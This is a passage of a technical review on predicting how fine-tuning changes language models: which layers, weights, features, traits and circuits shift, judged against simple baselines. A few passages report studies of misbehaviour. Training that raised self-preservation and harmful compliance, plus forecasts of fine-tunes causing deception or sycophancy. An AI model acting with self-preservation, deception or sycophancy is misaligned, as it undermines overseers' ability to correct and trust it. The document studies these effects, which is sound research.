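Chat tuning may have created the pattern. If it had already reworked certain layers to handle instructions, further training on instructions might rely on the same layers. The researchers' analysis of layer 12 in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat fits this, because the largest principal components of its activations seem to affect answer format, which is one of the main things chat tuning teaches. Removing the largest component preserved the meaning of 87% of the answers, and most of the changes were to set phrases such as "Sure! Here is the response".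 Removing the top three often made the model explain its reasoning.

Still, this is only one raw model, and it may differ in other ways. Its first fine-tune has to teach it to follow instructions from scratch, which could involve other layers. Repeating the experiment on several pairs of raw and chat models would help settle the matter. Until then, an auditor has much better grounds for using δ on a chat model than on a raw one.

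### Critical layers in the middle, largest changes at the end

In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the low-δ layers are in the middle of the network, but Billa and Li and colleagues found that activations usually change most near the output. These findings are compatible because the loss after swapping does not measure how far activations move.

Suppose fine-tuning alters only layer 12, which adds a change of size 1 to the residual stream, and each later layer enlarges that change by 10%. By layer 32, its size is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, so a comparison of activations would rank layer 32 as the most changed. Restoring layer 12's starting weights would undo the whole fine-tune, but restoring those of layers 28 to 32 would have no effect, because fine-tuning never changed them.

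The swapping procedure also covers the end of the network thinly, because the last two layers are never at the centre of a group and the final layer belongs to at most one group.

δ might even predict activation change worse than chance. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it ranks the late layers as the least affected, but activations usually change most in those layers. The results in *SliceFine* show that activation change depends on the training data. The claim that the training data hardly matters therefore applies only to the loss after swapping, and only for the kinds of dataset that Liu and colleagues tried.

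### The weights that reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights counted as unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to reinforcement learning using text that the model already finds likely. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left about 90% of the weights unchanged.

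Fine-tuning runs from the same starting model changed partly overlapping sets of weights. If the sets had matched fully, the starting model would largely determine where changes occur. Two runs with different random seeds each changed about 37% of the weights, and 60% of those changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The researchers also compared a model trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with one trained on different data by an online method called PRIME. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23% expected by chance.

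They then returned to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed in the first run. The PRIME version scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, slightly above the 69.8% from full training. The list of weights to train came from a finished run, so this is not a forecast. The list would not help to rank layers either, because the changed weights were spread almost evenly over the network. The exception was the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations and hardly changed.

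### Updates steered by the starting weights

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Path Not Taken*, arguing that the geometry of the starting weights steers reinforcement learning. They first criticised the fixed threshold of 0.00001 because it can miscount changes. Models usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Using a threshold that scales with each weight, they found that 36% to 92% of the weights stayed the same.

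The researchers compared five public models, all made from the same 1.5-billion-weight model with different data and algorithms. In layer 13, the Jaccard overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, against 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in another, compared with 60% at the matching chance level of 0.43. The overlap is therefore moderately above chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns early in training, and these stripes persisted.

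Their explanation has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning keeps the model's outputs close to what they were, so each update is small.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers the update away from each matrix's principal directions, which carry most of its strength.
3. BF16 rounding hides the smallest changes.

Part of the mathematics behind the second step is a bound on how far the principal directions can rotate. If θ is the largest angle between the old and new subspaces formed by the top k directions, then

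sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the update's largest singular value, and σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are neighbouring singular values of the starting matrix. The bound shows that a small update can't rotate well-separated directions much. That is true of any small update, so the bound does not explain why an update would land in one place rather than another.

The experiments test more directly where weights change. Zhu and colleagues marked the weights that contribute most to the principal directions, and found that reinforcement learning changed fewer of them than chance would predict and more of the weights that started out small. In another model, they rotated the weights or reordered the attention heads in two layers without changing what the model computed. The overlap between the weights changed in this model and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed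 high elsewhere.

This ties the location of the changes to the values in the starting matrices. But a rotation also changes the size of each weight and what each position represents. Reordering the heads would lower the overlap by itself, unless the researchers restored the original order before comparing. So the experiment does not separate the influence of the principal directions from simpler effects of weight size and position.

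Zhu and colleagues also made a forecast without any training data. Before training, they selected the weights that were small or outside the principal set, about 70% of the total, and trained only those. This run followed full training closely and reached similar accuracy, while training only the principal half of the weights did worst. The forecast is useful for deciding which weights to freeze, but it excludes less than a third of the model.

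### How much of this is rounding

The size of a weight may explain much of the pattern. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step. But BF16 only registers a change larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate, typically 0.000003, at each step. A weight of 0.0005 can therefore change visibly in one step, while a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction.

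Miahi and Belilovsky calculated from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding should hide 95% to 98% of single-step updates, and they measured about 99%. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats in a 30-billion-weight model. One step changed over 99% of the full-precision weights kept by the training program, but only 0.6% of their BF16 copies and 0.07% of their copies in a coarser 8-bit format.

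The size of the "subnetwork" also depends on the threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moves by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. After full reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-weight model, no weights qualified.

Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding alone can't explain why the same places change in different runs, because the training program keeps full-precision records in which small updates accumulate. They are right that something must make the location consistent, but the sizes of the starting weights could do so, since they are the same in every run. As with layers and depth, the fair baseline is a simple ranking, in this case of weights by size. Showing that the principal directions also matter would require comparing principal and non-principal weights of equal size, which Zhu and colleagues' masks do not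 do.

The optimiser also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with plain gradient descent. AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and plain gradient descent about 0.01%, yet their average scores were similar, at 69.5% and 70.0% respectively. A forecast of changed weights made from the starting model alone would be the same for both runs, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

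The training data also matters, at least outside reinforcement learning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the main directions of weight updates in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The overlap was 0.34 to 0.51 between runs that differed only in their random seed, 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different data, and 0.02 between random directions. The starting model accounts for some of the overlap, but changing the data removes most of it.

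Learning doesn't depend on a particular set of weights either. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of the weights in three models, and matched or exceeded the results of training all the weights. Different random selections worked, although their Jaccard overlap was below 0.005, about what you would expect by chance for two sets of that size. Unrestricted training may favour certain weights, but training others can work just as well.

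### From weights to representations

Even a perfect forecast of which weights change would not be enough to predict which activations change, because the effect of a weight change also depends on the activations it multiplies.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, compared the general and mathematical chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They ranked the output channels of the weight matrices (each channel is one number that a matrix computes) by how much the activations differed between the two models, and again by how much the weights differed. The top 1% of the two lists shared only 3.8% to 5.6% of their channels. This is about four to six times the 1% expected by chance, but choosing the top 1% by weight difference would still miss about 95% of the channels whose activations differed most. Neither model was fine-tuned from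 the other, so the overlap could be different for a model before and after a single fine-tune.

With LoRA, the weights can be even less informative. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* describes a 2026 experiment that adapted a pretrained network to predict brain activity, using 15 random seeds. The weight updates from two seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.026, because each seed confines its update to a different random set of directions. Yet the runs had learned nearly the same thing, since the resulting changes in their predictions had a correlation of 0.93.

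## Forecasts of features and traits made from the training data

Liu and colleagues' forecast doesn't use the fine-tuning data, so it is the same for an arithmetic dataset as for a flattery dataset. Predicting what a model will learn requires looking at the data. Several recent methods make this prediction without any training, by running the fine-tuning data through the starting model and reading its activations.

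Some of these methods predict which SAE features will change most. Others predict whether the model will move towards or away from a named trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The rest predict behaviour, such as how much the model's score on a law exam will change. Success at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at another. A method may predict that a feature will change but not whether it will get stronger or weaker, and activations can move in a "sycophancy" direction without the answers becoming noticeably more flattering.

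### Examples in the prompt as a rehearsal

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, use it as a stand-in for fine-tuning. Their SAE-based Transferability Score (STS) has two stages, and the first one finds the features:

1. Run questions from the fine-tuning dataset through the starting model and record the strength of every SAE feature.
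2. Run the questions again, this time with two of the dataset's other questions and their worked answers in front of each one.
3. For each feature, average the squared difference between the two runs.
4. Keep the 100 features with the largest averages.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. The SAE takes activations from layer 25 of 28 and has 28,672 features. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on LIMO and passed its new activations through the same SAE. Of the 100 features that had changed most, 57 were on the predicted list. The overlap was 62 for a dataset of programming problems and 57 for one of health conversations. Two random lists would share less than one feature on average.

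Random lists are a weak baseline, though, because a feature that takes large values on mathematics problems will show a large squared difference after almost any disturbance, and a feature that never responds to mathematics is unlikely to appear on either list. A fairer baseline would rank features by their average strength on the fine-tuning questions, or put unrelated examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the overlap only with the much lower overlap for raw activations. The doubts about whether SAEs exaggerate change also apply, since the same SAE produces both lists.

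Some evidence suggests that the predicted features matter for the task. The researchers froze the model and trained only small added layers that read 3,000 predicted features at each of five depths. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, while the same procedure with random features lowered it to 74.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3%, so training with the predicted features achieved about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

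### When a prompt can replace training

Mathematically, prompting a network with examples should somewhat resemble training it on them. Attention adds up information from the examples in the prompt, giving more weight to those that match the current token. Irie and colleagues' formula for a trained layer is also a sum over examples, each weighted by its overlap with the current input. Some theorists go further and argue that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent inside the network.

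Direct comparisons don't support a close match between how in-context examples and fine-tuning change a model's representations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, gave small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models the same examples either in the prompt or as training data. The activations at the answer tokens were poorly aligned between the two conditions, especially in the middle layers. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models*, also found that the two methods produced very different internal structures. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), the average shift from in-context examples was nearly at right angles to the average shift from LoRA.

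In-context learning and fine-tuning can share 57 of their top 100 features because layer 25 is close to the output, where the two kinds of change agree better, and because STS squares each difference, which removes its sign. For example, if examples in the prompt change three features by (3, −3, 0) and fine-tuning changes them by (3, 3, 0), the two changes are at right angles, but the top two features are the same. The first stage of STS may therefore find the right features even when in-context learning pushes some of them the wrong way.

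Reinforcement learning is one case where the substitution fails. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and used the reference solutions as in-context examples. The overlap was much lower than for supervised fine-tuning, and STS no longer tracked the changes in performance. When they replaced the predicted features with the ones that had actually changed, STS again correlated strongly with performance, so the problem was in the first stage, which predicts the features. This may be because GRPO trains the model on its own answers rather than on reference solutions. Highly graded answers from the starting model might work better as examples.

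The substitution may also be less reliable for chat models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed models towards one of 24 traits at a time and measured the side effects on the others. The side effects of eight in-context examples had a rank correlation with those of fine-tuning of 0.67 in the raw version of Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.16 in the chat version. This may be because fine-tuning the chat model tended to make it more like the raw model whatever the target trait, while examples in a prompt leave the chat training intact. Zhang and colleagues still found a large overlap when they tested only chat models, but they compared features on similar text, whereas Hunter and colleagues compared behaviour across traits.

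Two examples also can't convey something that takes a whole dataset to learn, such as an arbitrary table of word substitutions.

### From features to exam scores

The second stage of STS asks which other subjects depend on the predicted features. For law, say, the simpler version adds up the strengths of the 100 features on law questions. The other version measures how much those features change when five worked law examples are added to the prompt:

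STS = average over questions of Σ (fⱼ with examples − fⱼ without)²

The sum runs over the 100 predicted features. A high STS means that fine-tuning should change the model's performance on that subject a lot, in either direction.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on LIMO and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subjects. Scores fell in nearly all subjects. Qwen lost 2.9 points on the exam's mathematics questions, although it had improved by 6.6 points on a test closer to its training data. The table shows the correlation between STS and the size of the change.

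| Model | STS from feature strength | STS from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

With the second version, Qwen's correlation was 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on health conversations. Simpler predictors did badly for Qwen on LIMO. The similarity between the model's representations of the training problems and of the exam questions gave a correlation of 0.11, and raw activation strength gave 0.03. Even the similarity between the starting and tuned models' representations, which can be measured only after training, gave 0.61.

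But these correlations cover only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out those in the middle makes a correlation look stronger. If the correlation were 0.5 over all 14 subjects, keeping only four from each end would typically raise it to about 0.6.

Engineering also has a large influence on the results. Scores on it fell by 9 to 12 points in every model, far more than on most other subjects. Because engineering scores fell most each time, one model's changes predict another's well. Across the 13 subjects with published changes for both Llama and Qwen, the sizes of the two models' changes have a correlation of 0.77, about as high as STS achieves. Without engineering, the correlation drops to 0.47. Unlike this comparison, STS doesn't require fine-tuning another model first, but a test on more subjects would show more clearly how much STS adds.

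### Projecting the data onto a trait

A forecaster worried about a particular trait can look for it directly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a typical way to extract a trait direction. The researchers write five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. They combine each prompt with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite. The trait direction is the difference between the averages of these two sets, scaled to length 1.

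To forecast the effect of a dataset, Chen, Arditi and colleagues compare its answers with the ones the starting model would have given. The projection difference is

ΔP = average over examples of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v

Here x is a question, y is the dataset's answer, y′ is the starting model's own answer, h is the activation at a chosen layer and v is the trait direction. The subtraction plays the same role as the error signal in a gradient step. If the starting model's answers are already at least as flattering as the dataset's, the model has little flattery left to learn, even from very flattering data.

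The following example uses invented numbers, with two-number activations and a sycophancy direction of v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Example | Dataset's answer | Its projection | Model's own answer | Its projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) | 4.6 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (1, 3) | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 7) | 5.6 | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 4.4 |

The average difference is 1.8, which predicts that sycophancy will increase, even though the second example pushes the other way. To predict the size of the increase, the forecaster also needs results from earlier fine-tunes of the same model. If a dataset with ΔP = 0.5 had raised a sycophancy score by 10 points and one with ΔP = 2.5 had raised it by 50, a straight line through the two would predict a rise of 36 points here.

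*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) points out that a trait direction may have a large generic component that almost any dataset would align with. A positive ΔP for a single dataset is therefore not enough to conclude that the trait will increase, which is another reason to compare datasets.

Gröger and colleagues tested whether the average change in activations could describe a whole fine-tune, using 18 language models and 17 tasks. After LoRA training, the change in each input's activation had an average cosine of 0.91 with the mean change over all inputs. A LoRA with random weights scored 0.84, presumably because the activations have a lot in common to begin with, so the 0.91 is only limited evidence that training produces a shared shift.

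Their other experiment is more convincing. They froze the model and trained a single vector per layer, which they added to every input. This scored 74.6% on average, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the untrained model. The vectors were also similar in direction to LoRA's average shift, with a cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA. A forecast of the average shift could capture much of fine-tuning's effect on tasks like these. It would also suit narrow fine-tuning, where the Activation Difference Lens can be used to identify the subject of the training data from an average shift.

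### Predicting the values of Olmo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applies the idea to 265 values, from "trauma responsiveness" to "luxury". It studies Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers released its training data and a copy of the model from every stage of training. The test has 43,960 questions that each make the model favour one value over another. A second language model judges the answers, and a statistical method like those used to rate chess players turns the results into a score for each value.

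The scores changed most during supervised instruction tuning and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning raised values related to safety, but DPO then lowered them.

The researchers tried to predict such changes from the dataset and the model before that stage. For supervised fine-tuning, they subtracted the activations for the model's own answer from those for the dataset's answer, as in the projection difference. For DPO, they subtracted the activations for the worse answer in each pair from those for the better one. They averaged these differences over the dataset, projected the average onto a direction for each value and ranked the values. A second version used the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The baseline used text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to summarise what a text is about.

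Most forecasts were better than chance, including those for several other models and datasets. Activations worked better for DPO, but text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning, so reading the starting model's activations was often unnecessary. The exception was a dataset of buggy code, where text embeddings detected only harmless programming questions and failed to predict that some safety values would fall. Forecasts from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes. Using only 1% of a dataset gave much the same forecasts as using all of it.

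Refusals complicate these results because, for many values, the answer that best expresses the value is a refusal to help. A model that starts refusing more will therefore appear to change dozens of values together. Ranking the values by how often their best answers are refusals sometimes matched the actual changes as well as the forecast did, although that ranking doesn't indicate whether refusals will rise or fall. In a new test without refusals, the values still tended to change together. As with neighbouring layers, the 265 values therefore provide far fewer than 265 independent tests.

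The forecasts did not work for Olmo 3's own two supervised stages. The researchers suggest that the model's original answers are no longer a useful comparison when training changes the model a great deal or starts from a base model. The forecast also failed for DPO on a harmlessness dataset. The better answer in each pair was safer than the worse one, so the forecast was that the model would become safer. It became less safe, because even the better answers were much less safe than what it would have written itself.

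The researchers also swapped the better and worse answers in 16,000 of Olmo 3's DPO pairs. Swapping reverses the forecast without changing its size, yet training on the swapped pairs changed the values more, and more predictably, than training on the originals. This model was easier to make safer than less safe, which a forecast based only on the average difference between answers would not predict. The researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive", which seems fair.

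### Predicting behaviour

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast behaviour without using a trait direction. They average the starting model's activations over the training data, add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and take the resulting behaviour as the forecast. They tested this on datasets that encourage a preference without mentioning it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item when asked for its favourite.

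| Preference | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third predicts the right direction but only a small fraction of the change, and the fourth predicts the wrong direction. New York also nearly disappeared from the answers (0.8%) after fine-tuning on neutral data, so the drop was probably a side effect of fine-tuning itself, which could not have been predicted from the content of the data.

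Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple of the average that gave the best result for each forecast, but a real forecaster would have to choose it beforehand. In their safety tests, subtracting the average sometimes had the same effect as adding it. With one harmless dataset, adding twice the average raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 47.25%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 48%. This suggests the method partly measures how the model reacts to any disturbance.

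Forecasts of behaviour should also be compared with methods that don't use activations. Hunter and colleagues tested several ways to predict the side effects of supervised fine-tuning on other traits. The best was to fine-tune other models on the same data and assume similar side effects (ρ = 0.71). Assuming that every fine-tune of a model has the same side effects, whatever trait it targets, gave 0.58. This baseline is equivalent to ranking layers by number, and a forecast made from the training data should at least beat it. Claude Opus 5.5, predicting from descriptions of the traits and the experiment, scored about 0.35.

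Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) had language models read training data and predict whether fine-tuning on it would cause failures such as deception. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. A combined method reached 0.80. A language model rated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and a simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each failure had followed earlier fine-tunes and how often the target model already showed it.

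### Changes that nobody thought to measure

A method that projects data onto chosen directions can only predict changes in the traits those directions represent. Hunter and colleagues found side effects that a developer could easily overlook when choosing them. Training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened their self-preservation. A developer who checked the cooperation dataset only for sycophancy would have had no warning of the increased compliance. Wang and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because someone has to think to ask about New York.

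Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from SAE features, so they don't have to name a trait first. Using a version of Llama-3.1-8B and the DPO dataset Dolci, they grouped features that tend to be active together. They based their forecast on which groups were more active in the better answers than in the worse ones. They then ran the training and compared the features in answers from the models before and after it. Across the whole dataset, the forecast accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. For particular kinds of prompt, it accounted for 58%, partly because some kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data.

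The method gave warning of problems that few people would have thought to look for, such as more sycophancy about physics and more links in answers on sensitive topics. It also correctly predicted that the model would refuse fewer unsafe requests. But the two models wrote different answers, so the 90% reflects what the tuned model writes about and how it writes, and doesn't show that the model would represent the same text differently.

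An SAE is also a list of directions, though a much longer one, and it can miss a change that has no feature of its own. But a forecaster can measure how much of the expected shift a list leaves out. In the invented sycophancy example, the average difference between the dataset's answers and the model's own is (−1, 3), which has a squared length of 10. The sycophancy direction accounts for 1.8², or 3.24, of that. The forecast doesn't cover the rest, which is about two thirds of the shift measured by squared length.

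## Forecasts of neurons and circuits

A developer who knows which features a dataset will strengthen still has to decide which weights to train, because a feature usually involves many neurons. In static localisation, the developer finds the circuit that the starting model uses for the task, trains it and freezes everything else. This should work if fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms that the model already has, and early circuit studies found that it often does. More recent studies suggest that fine-tuning also uses parts of the model outside this circuit, and two papers from 2026 try to predict which parts.

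### Why the old circuit might be enough

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how language models keep track of objects. Their prompts list seven boxes with one object each ("The apple is in Box F") and end with "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic (Goat with LoRA, FLoat without).

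To find the circuit, the researchers copied activations from a corrupted run into one path at a time and recorded the effect on the answer. Working backwards from the output, they collected 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed little, which left 72. They tested these 72 heads by replacing the output of each head outside this set with its average. They then repeated the test in the tuned models with the same 72 heads.

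| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% |

Guessing gives 14%, and random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less.

The heads also had the same functions after fine-tuning. Some computed the position of the right object in the list, and others used that position to fetch the object. Copying the fetching heads' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the tuned model. Llama-7B could use these outputs directly, so fine-tuning had improved them without changing how they encode the answer.

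This is good evidence that the old circuit survives, but a forecast also has to include any heads that join it. Prakash and colleagues found 175 heads in Goat's own circuit. Of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit, 54 were in Goat's circuit in the same role, compared with about four expected by chance. If a forecast copied Llama's circuit, 75% of its heads would therefore be correct, but it would include only 31% of Goat's circuit. The totals for FLoat are the same.

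The circuit may have grown less than these numbers suggest. The researchers decided how many heads to collect before dropping the weak ones, and they collected 90 for Llama and 200 for each arithmetic model. Goat's 175 heads also work well in Llama-7B, where they score 77%, above the whole model's 66%. Many of the "new" heads could probably help before fine-tuning, so a longer list from the starting model might have included them. (The researchers' own guess is that some of the heads outside Goat's circuit work against the right answer.)

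Neither Goat nor FLoat was trained to track objects. Static localisation normally uses the circuit for the task the developer is about to train the model on, and that circuit could change more than the object-tracking circuit.

### A small addition to an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to count letters in a string, mostly a's, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

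In models that had learned this shortcut, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the models worse at the new task. The researchers call such a small addition a wrapper around the old ability. A linear probe could usually still read the number of a's from the models' activations.

They found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them on stories with twists again. Within 30 steps, 44% to 88% of the models' stories contained a twist, depending on the method used to remove twists. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached 31% in the same number of steps.

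The old ability stays where static localisation would place it, but the change itself is in the wrapper. Jain and colleagues often found wrappers in the second half of the network, but finding them required the tuned model, which a forecaster doesn't have. A developer who trained only the starting model's circuit for counting a's might freeze the neurons that would otherwise have learned to add one. The neuron counts come from runs with a small learning rate and a shortcut in the data, so ordinary fine-tuning may not produce such tidy additions.

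### Tasks the starting model does badly

Fine-tuning is less likely to build a new circuit for a task the model can already do. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore chose five kinds of mathematical task on which the starting model scored only 16% to 40%. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints, keeping the strongest 5% of connections.

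The components in the circuit stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers. The stability of the components is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has only a few hundred of them. A circuit with thousands of connections, like this one, can include most of those components, which leaves little room for the list to change.

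The researchers then used these changes to set LoRA's rank in each layer, giving a rank of 32 to the five layers whose connections had changed most and a rank of 8 to the others. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, this allocation scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked the five layers at random. On multiplication and division, the gain was only half a point.

The method compares circuits from before and after fine-tuning, so it isn't a forecast, but a variation comes closer to one. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, Wang and colleagues combined the circuits for the two kinds of arithmetic and used the result to pick the layers. This scored 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% using random layers. A developer who has already fine-tuned a model on the parts of a task might therefore be able to predict roughly which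 layers the whole task will need.

### How far circuits move

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen and colleagues, May 2026) makes the strongest case against static localisation. One of its two measures for tracking circuits is circuit distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the connections' importance. If three connections have importances of 5, 3 and 1 before training and 1, 3 and 6 afterwards, the distance is 4 + 0 + 5 = 9, before the researchers adjust for differences in scale between tasks.

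The other measure, circuit stability, is the rank correlation between circuits extracted from two random fifths of the data. A low value means that the circuit depends heavily on which examples the researchers used. They interpret this as a sign that the model does not yet have a fixed way of doing the task.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on one target task at a time, usually together with a set of science questions meant to preserve the models' general abilities. In Mistral-7B, circuits moved further in attention than in the MLPs on these four tasks:

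| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Recalling facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Recalling facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The distances are in units of 0.00001. The first two tasks are skills that depend mostly on attention. The other two depend more on MLPs, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that MLP circuits move less because MLPs have far more weights, which makes what they store harder to change.

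The measures may explain part of the gap. Circuit distance is a sum, and a transformer has many more attention heads than MLPs, so attention would have a larger total even if every connection changed equally. Dividing by the number of connections would make the comparison fairer. Attention circuits are also less stable, so noise adds more to their distance. The pattern did not hold on a task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, where the MLP distance was slightly larger than the attention distance (0.95 against 0.89).

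The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples from three tasks that it already answered perfectly, and its attention circuits still moved by 0.80 to 1.06. They moved by 1.35 to 1.89 for three tasks that the model did badly at first. Accuracy on the already perfect examples fell by 3 to 7 points. Some of the circuit movement must be noise, but good performance on a task before fine-tuning does not guarantee that the model's circuit for that task will stay the same.

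### 800 chosen components against 800 random ones

To test static localisation directly, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in three ways. They trained all the weights, only the 800 components (single weight matrices) that were most important according to the starting model's circuit, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. 800 components is about a fifth of the total.

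On arithmetic, training only the chosen components and training only random ones both worked better than full training, but the chosen components did not do substantially better than the random ones. The researchers conclude that freezing most of the model helps by simplifying optimisation, and that the circuit adds little because it leaves out components that the tuned model would have come to need.

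Accuracy changed little with the number of components. Between 500 and 4,000 components, it was 71% to 76% with the chosen ones and 72% to 75% with random ones. The researchers report that circuit analysis works best at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but training that many means training nearly 80% of all components, so the training is barely localised.

It is not clear how much the model learned in this test. The researchers write that accuracy on arithmetic did not rise above its starting level, but in another experiment they count arithmetic among the tasks with a starting accuracy below 40% and report a gain of about 33 points. If the model learned little, the test could not show much about where learning should happen. Even if it learned a lot, the circuit may have tied with random components either because it is a bad forecast or because almost any fifth of the model can learn the task.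 The second explanation is plausible for at least some tasks, since Adewuyi and colleagues succeeded with a random 1% of the weights.

### Why localisation seems to work on knowledge

Developers also use localisation to edit single facts or make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and often report that it works much better than random choice for these tasks. (Hase and colleagues had questioned in 2023 whether localisation shows where to edit a fact.) Chen and colleagues think the advantage comes from the choice of task. Knowledge depends mainly on MLPs, whose circuits move less during training, so the old circuit is still roughly right afterwards.

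They tested this by making Mistral-7B forget either biological knowledge or the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. The first number in each cell is how well the model forgot (100% minus its accuracy), and the second is its accuracy on the science questions it was supposed to keep answering.

| Components trained | Biology | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% / 46.7% | 87.3% / 32.4% |
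| Random | 71.6% / 44.1% | 95.2% / 35.9% |
| Chosen from the circuit | 73.6% / 45.7% | 95.5% / 36.7% |

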